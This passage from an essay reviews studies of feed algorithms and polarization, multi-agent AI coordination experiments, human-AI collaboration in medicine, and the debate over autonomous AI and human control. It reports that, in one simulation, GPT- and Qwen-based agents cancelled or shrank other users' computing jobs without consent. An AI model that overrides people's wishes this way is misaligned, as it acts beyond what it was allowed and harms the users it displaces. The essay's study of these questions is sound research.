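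Two studies of the 2020 US election did measure beliefs. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months. The users spent much less time on the platforms, but their polarization didn't change significantly. Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, ran an experiment with more than 23,000 users to test the effect of cutting content from like-minded sources by about a third, which is close to turning down γ. They found no measurable effect on any of the eight attitudes they measured.

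The newer results are less uniform. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a video site that resembled YouTube and gave nearly 9,000 people either balanced or slanted recommendations. Even heavy slanting had little effect on their policy views. But Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, found a measurable effect when they used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in people's X feeds. Within ten days, feelings towards the other party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale.

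*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week experiment run in 2023. Users who switched from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards more conservative positions on several issues. Switching the other way had no comparable effect, probably because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after switching it off. Neither switch significantly changed how people felt about the opposing party.

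That asymmetry matters for the earlier null results, because if a feed changes whom people follow, turning off the algorithm for three months won't undo what it did over the previous ten years. Testing individuals also misses any effect the algorithm has on the whole conversation. Someone with a chronological feed still talks to friends whose feeds are algorithmic and reads posts by people who write for the algorithm, so such effects reach both groups and don't show up when researchers compare them.

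This is a fair reply, but it only explains why the experiments could have missed a collective effect and isn't evidence that one exists. If researchers dismiss every null result because the experiment was too short or too focused on individuals, no experiment can refute the claim. Those who believe in slow feedback should say in advance how large an effect they expect and how soon.

Google's traffic test suggests that researchers could look for collective harm by changing the system for a whole community at once. Switching on alternate days works for roads because they mostly empty overnight. Opinions and friendships carry over, so a platform would need to assign different rankings to whole communities with few links between them, such as separate language groups or regions, for a year or more. Researchers would need opinion surveys before, during and after the test, as well as the platform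 records that Pedreschi and colleagues want. If communities whose rankings strongly favoured similar views didn't grow more divided than the others, the model would be wrong about how ranking affects division, which it was built to explain.

Only the platforms can run such a test, and Pedreschi has worked on getting researchers access to them. In 2021 he co-wrote a report, led by Alistair Knott, for the Global Partnership on AI, an international body set up by governments. It proposed a method for studying the effects of recommenders in collaboration with social media companies. CEIMIA's *Transparency mechanisms for social media recommender algorithms* describes how the project team reviewed the possible methods, concluded that the companies' own were best, and proposed a fact-finding exercise in which outside researchers would use those methods to test worrying claims. Three years after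 the report, Pedreschi and colleagues were still asking for access.

### AI agents

Recommenders leave the final choice to a person, but AI agents increasingly act for their users. This makes AI's collective effects easier to study, because researchers can run the same group of agents many times.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a team in which each user had their own agent with a single "coordinator" agent that served everyone. It tested five recent models on 77 scenarios in four simulated settings where users with different goals shared a limited resource. The table gives average results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 when the agents in a team could message one another.

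| Setting | What counts as success | One agent for everyone (Opus / Sonnet) | One agent per user (Opus / Sonnet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Programmers merging code before a deadline | Value of merged code, as a share of the best possible | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Patients seeking urgent appointments at a full clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% / 74% | 71% / 65% |

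In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals, bookings and trips, and the coordinator honored a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

These gaps are large, but many came from ordinary failures rather than from good individual decisions that together produced a bad outcome. In the computing task, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the group bookings, the request almost always reached the agent that placed the order, but often only after that agent had already ordered. An agent that does nothing, or orders before reading its messages, isn't serving its own user well either.

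Some behavior set the individual against the group in a way Pedreschi might recognize, but here the group tended to benefit. In the computing task, agents running on the GPT and Qwen models canceled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, and runs with such interference usually scored higher overall. Because these gains came from overriding other people's wishes, AI shouldn't be judged by collective results alone.

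Paliskara and colleagues also found that fairly simple fixes worked, although each setting needed a different one. When they reran failed group bookings with Opus 5, 73% succeeded if agents were blocked from checking out until they had read their messages, against 46% with no change. At the clinic, clearer instructions about urgent patients raised the Opus 5 team from 71% to 95%, well above its coordinator. Separate agents therefore don't have to do badly as a group. But someone has to be able to set the rules, and there may be no such person in a shared space that nobody runs.

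A smaller experiment more closely resembles the traffic jam. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each had to send a job to one of two services, A or B, without seeing the others' choices. A could handle six jobs and B could handle two. When agents running on Anthropic's Haiku model learned that A had just completed a job, all nine chose A in each of 24 trials. Each time, six jobs succeeded, three failed and B went unused. The information about A was true and each agent used it sensibly, but they had identical instructions and so reached the same conclusion.

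Randomness would help here for the same reason as on the roads. If each agent had independently chosen A with a probability of three in four, the group would have completed about 7.4 jobs on average. If a coordinator had assigned the jobs, the group could have completed eight.

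## Whether AI should assist people or act on its own

AI agents already carry out whole tasks for their users, and some companies want them to do far more. OpenAI's charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, commits the company to trying to build artificial general intelligence, defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that made every worker ten times as productive but still needed those workers wouldn't meet this definition. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI nonetheless expects the human role to become more important, with people setting direction, making tradeoffs and taking responsibility.

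Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that AI will mainly assist people only while its abilities are limited. They founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. They give the example of cleaning, where a person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a thousand robots working alone can clean a thousand rooms at once. They think autonomous machines will have the same advantage in virtually every job, and that countries that refuse to move beyond assistance will fall far behind. They welcome full automation because they expect it to bring material abundance and cures that greatly extend people's lives.

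They also think nobody can prevent it. Inventors often reach the same result independently, as Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult did with aluminum smelting in 1886, and governments failed to contain the printing press and strong encryption. Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, replied that society can choose to develop some technologies before others. Jan Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, objected that the argument leaves out the possibility that humanity could get better at acting together.

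Barnett and colleagues concede that countries restricted nuclear power, which they say was easy because coal and gas work about as well for nearly the same price. This concession seems to damage their argument more than either reply does, because by the same reasoning society could restrict autonomous AI wherever a person working with AI does about as well. Their conclusion therefore depends on how much better autonomous AI does than a person working with AI, which will vary from task to task.

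The case for assistance mostly concerns control. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, wants people and AI to collaborate and make up for each other's weaknesses, but with people leading and making the final decision. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues go further in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), arguing that the risks to people grow as they give up more control. Erik Brynjolfsson argues in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that workers lose bargaining power when machines can replace them, and come to depend on whoever controls the machines, while workers whom machines assist can still insist on a share of the gains.

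These authors are partly answering different questions: who performs better, who is accountable for the result, and who holds power. Experiments can measure performance. They are also somewhat relevant to accountability, since it is hard to justify making someone responsible for decisions that their involvement makes worse. But experiments can't settle who should hold power, because a very accurate system could still mainly benefit its owner.

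### Who performs better

The broadest evidence, now a few years old, comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. Vaccaro and colleagues looked for human-AI synergy, which means the combination does better than either the person or the AI alone.

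On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the combination would score about 6 points above the person and 2 points below the better of the two.

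People and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when the task was to choose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). They did better when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19), though with only 34 results this gain could be due to chance.

Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered more. Combinations gained when people were better (*g* = 0.46) and lost when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same interface and equally accurate AI for different tasks. In judging whether hotel reviews were real or fake, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to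 trust the AI.

Some arithmetic shows why helping gets harder as AI improves. Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases. A person reviews its answers, corrects a share *c* of its errors, and replaces a share *w* of its right answers with wrong ones. Then:

accuracy together = *a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *aw*

If the AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and a doctor corrects half of its 100 errors, the doctor improves the overall result only if they change fewer than 50 of the 900 right answers, or about 5.6%, to wrong ones. If the AI is right in 990 cases, the same doctor corrects only five errors, so they must spoil fewer than five of the 990 right answers, or about 0.5%.

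*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that the experiments in the meta-analysis mostly used older systems that sort items into categories, not today's language models. But three medical studies of language models found a similar pattern.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work on up to six written cases, with or without a language model. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports how the model, GPT-4, scored on its own. An April 2026 paper in *Science* by Brodeur and colleagues included a test of how to manage patients' care, and Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* gives the results. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial of a more structured approach with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI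 each assessed a case separately, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed.

| Study | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 trial, diagnostic reasoning | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Brodeur and colleagues, managing care | 34% | 41% | 42% |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, diagnosis | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |

Physicians with AI never scored higher than the AI alone. In the 2024 trial, access to the model made no significant difference to their scores. Physicians did better with the structured approach, and their remaining gap to the AI alone was not statistically significant, so how people and AI work together probably matters as well as how good each is.

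Other studies have found synergy between people and AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly, and people working with the GPT-4o model did better than GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions that the AI couldn't solve, so they weren't just copying its answers. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants who made inventory decisions with a language model's help outperformed the better of the two working separately by about 10%. Both the people and the models also had recommendations from a conventional inventory algorithm.

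Microsoft reported a much larger gap between physicians and AI in October 2026, when it published Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) alongside a paper in *Science*. Its system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of clinical experts. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that the system chooses questions for the patient, orders tests and revises its hypotheses as results come in. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an early version of the study, describes how the researchers turned 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. A separate language model released information from the case file only on request.

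MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in 83% of these cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians did so in 36% of them with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

Microsoft compared the AI with individual physicians. It reported no results for physicians working with MAI-DxO, so we don't know whether a physician would improve the AI's decisions or make them worse. Access to references alone raised the physicians' score by 14 points, which suggests that access to specialist colleagues could narrow the gap further. Microsoft also plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but the study it describes would compare the AI's assessments with those physicians make independently, not test physicians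 using the AI.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Pedreschi relies on explanations to help a doctor judge when to trust an AI tool. In the formula, a good explanation should raise *c* without raising *w*. The evidence that explanations do this is weak. Across the older experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor information about the AI's confidence significantly affected the results. They suggested that researchers pay less attention to both.

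An average could hide some formats of AI advice that work. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several formats in radiology and found that the choice mattered a lot. Physicians who received the model's standard answer were 5 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and those who received a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate, but neither gain was statistically significant. Overall accuracy is also an imperfect measure, because it can rise when people accept good advice more readily, even if they catch no more of the AI's mistakes.

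*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compares an AI's judgments with those of small groups of people on 3,957 items collected from safety-related tasks. The AI was right on 65.3% of the items. On another 12.7%, the people were right and the AI was wrong, so a method that always chose correctly between them would have been right on 78%.

None of the methods the researchers tried consistently achieved this gain. People could correct some of the model's errors, but AI assistance made them less likely to do so. Methods that decided which items to send to people didn't reliably improve accuracy across tasks. Future studies of explanations should report how many errors people catch and how many right answers they change to wrong ones, since a single accuracy score combines the two.

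### If AI decides better alone

Pedreschi wants to judge a decision process by the quality of the final decision. By that test, an AI that decides better alone than with a person should sometimes decide alone.

The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors made this argument for medicine in *JAMA* in August 2026. In the extract published as Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, they predict that AI alone will probably outperform both physicians working alone and physicians using AI at "cognitive" tasks such as diagnosis and managing chronic disease. They expect that physicians who check the AI's work will make the results worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarizes their reasons. People often override algorithms even after learning that they are more accurate, and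 experts do so most. Physicians who rely on AI may also lose the skills needed to supervise it.

Much of the evidence Emanuel and colleagues cite comes from simulated cases. One exception is a 2023 randomized trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. They reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients under standard care. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians in radiology and that language models can still behave unpredictably. Two coauthors have a financial interest: Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

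Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, replied that doing better on measurable tasks does not necessarily make patients healthier. In a randomized trial in Kenyan clinics, AI support improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce the rate of treatment failure. Ranji's point is a good reason to wait for better evidence, but it would no longer apply if autonomous systems did improve patients' health. The trial also tested AI as an assistant, so it doesn't particularly support assistance over autonomy.

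Others appeal to responsibility. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, insists that "physicians have to be in the loop". Crowley and Lukowicz hold that AI can't bear moral or legal responsibility. Greater accuracy wouldn't change that, but a physician still wouldn't need to approve each decision, because a hospital or the seller could be liable instead. Emanuel, Alon Bergman and Robert Wachter have proposed licensing autonomous medical AI much as states license doctors, according to Axios' *Future of Health Care*. For now, epocrates notes, regulation and liability rules are still based on human supervision. If the supervisor can't improve the decisions, though, supervision may mostly serve to give patients someone to hold responsible.

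Crowley and Lukowicz also defend the right to contest a decision, and the case for that right is stronger. A system that is right 99% of the time still makes 10,000 mistakes in a million decisions, and the people affected need a way to get them corrected. People may also object to a system's goal, even when its decisions are accurate. But contesting a decision requires a person with the authority and knowledge to review disputed cases, not one who takes part in every case.

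That reviewer needs skills, so deskilling is a problem for AI autonomy as well as an argument for it. Emanuel and colleagues cite endoscopists whose skills declined after exposure to AI-assisted colonoscopy. Those doctors were using AI as an assistant, so keeping people in the loop isn't enough to protect their skills. They would probably also need regular practice without AI. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has a broader worry, reported by Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, that people could stop understanding the financial, political and scientific systems that shape their lives.

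Pedreschi and colleagues' concern about collective effects would also still apply even if AI got better at individual cases. If every hospital used the same model, the same mistake could reach patients everywhere. Doctors would be a weak safeguard if they all tended to accept the model's advice, much as drivers accept the same shortcut.

These replies support liability, appeals, practice without AI and checks on whole systems, but they don't show that a professional should always have the final say. Pedreschi's wording doesn't require that either, since he asks whether AI makes people better able to choose, and in medicine those people include patients. A patient who can't get an appointment might gain more control from an autonomous system than from a rule that a doctor must approve its advice.

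### The November 2026 dispute

In November 2026, AI companies argued publicly over how much power AI should have. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that we should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said people should have agency over the future.

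Anthropic replied that Amodei has often advocated human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Castro reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favors surrendering free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of using phrases such as "human control and agency" to position themselves commercially and politically without changing what they build. Axios stood by its story.

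Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction is useful because performance tests can help decide whether AI should drive, but they can't make its rule legitimate. Some uses fall in between. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people, perhaps using principles derived from human values. A company could call that a task, but whoever sets those principles would have a great deal of power over everyone else.
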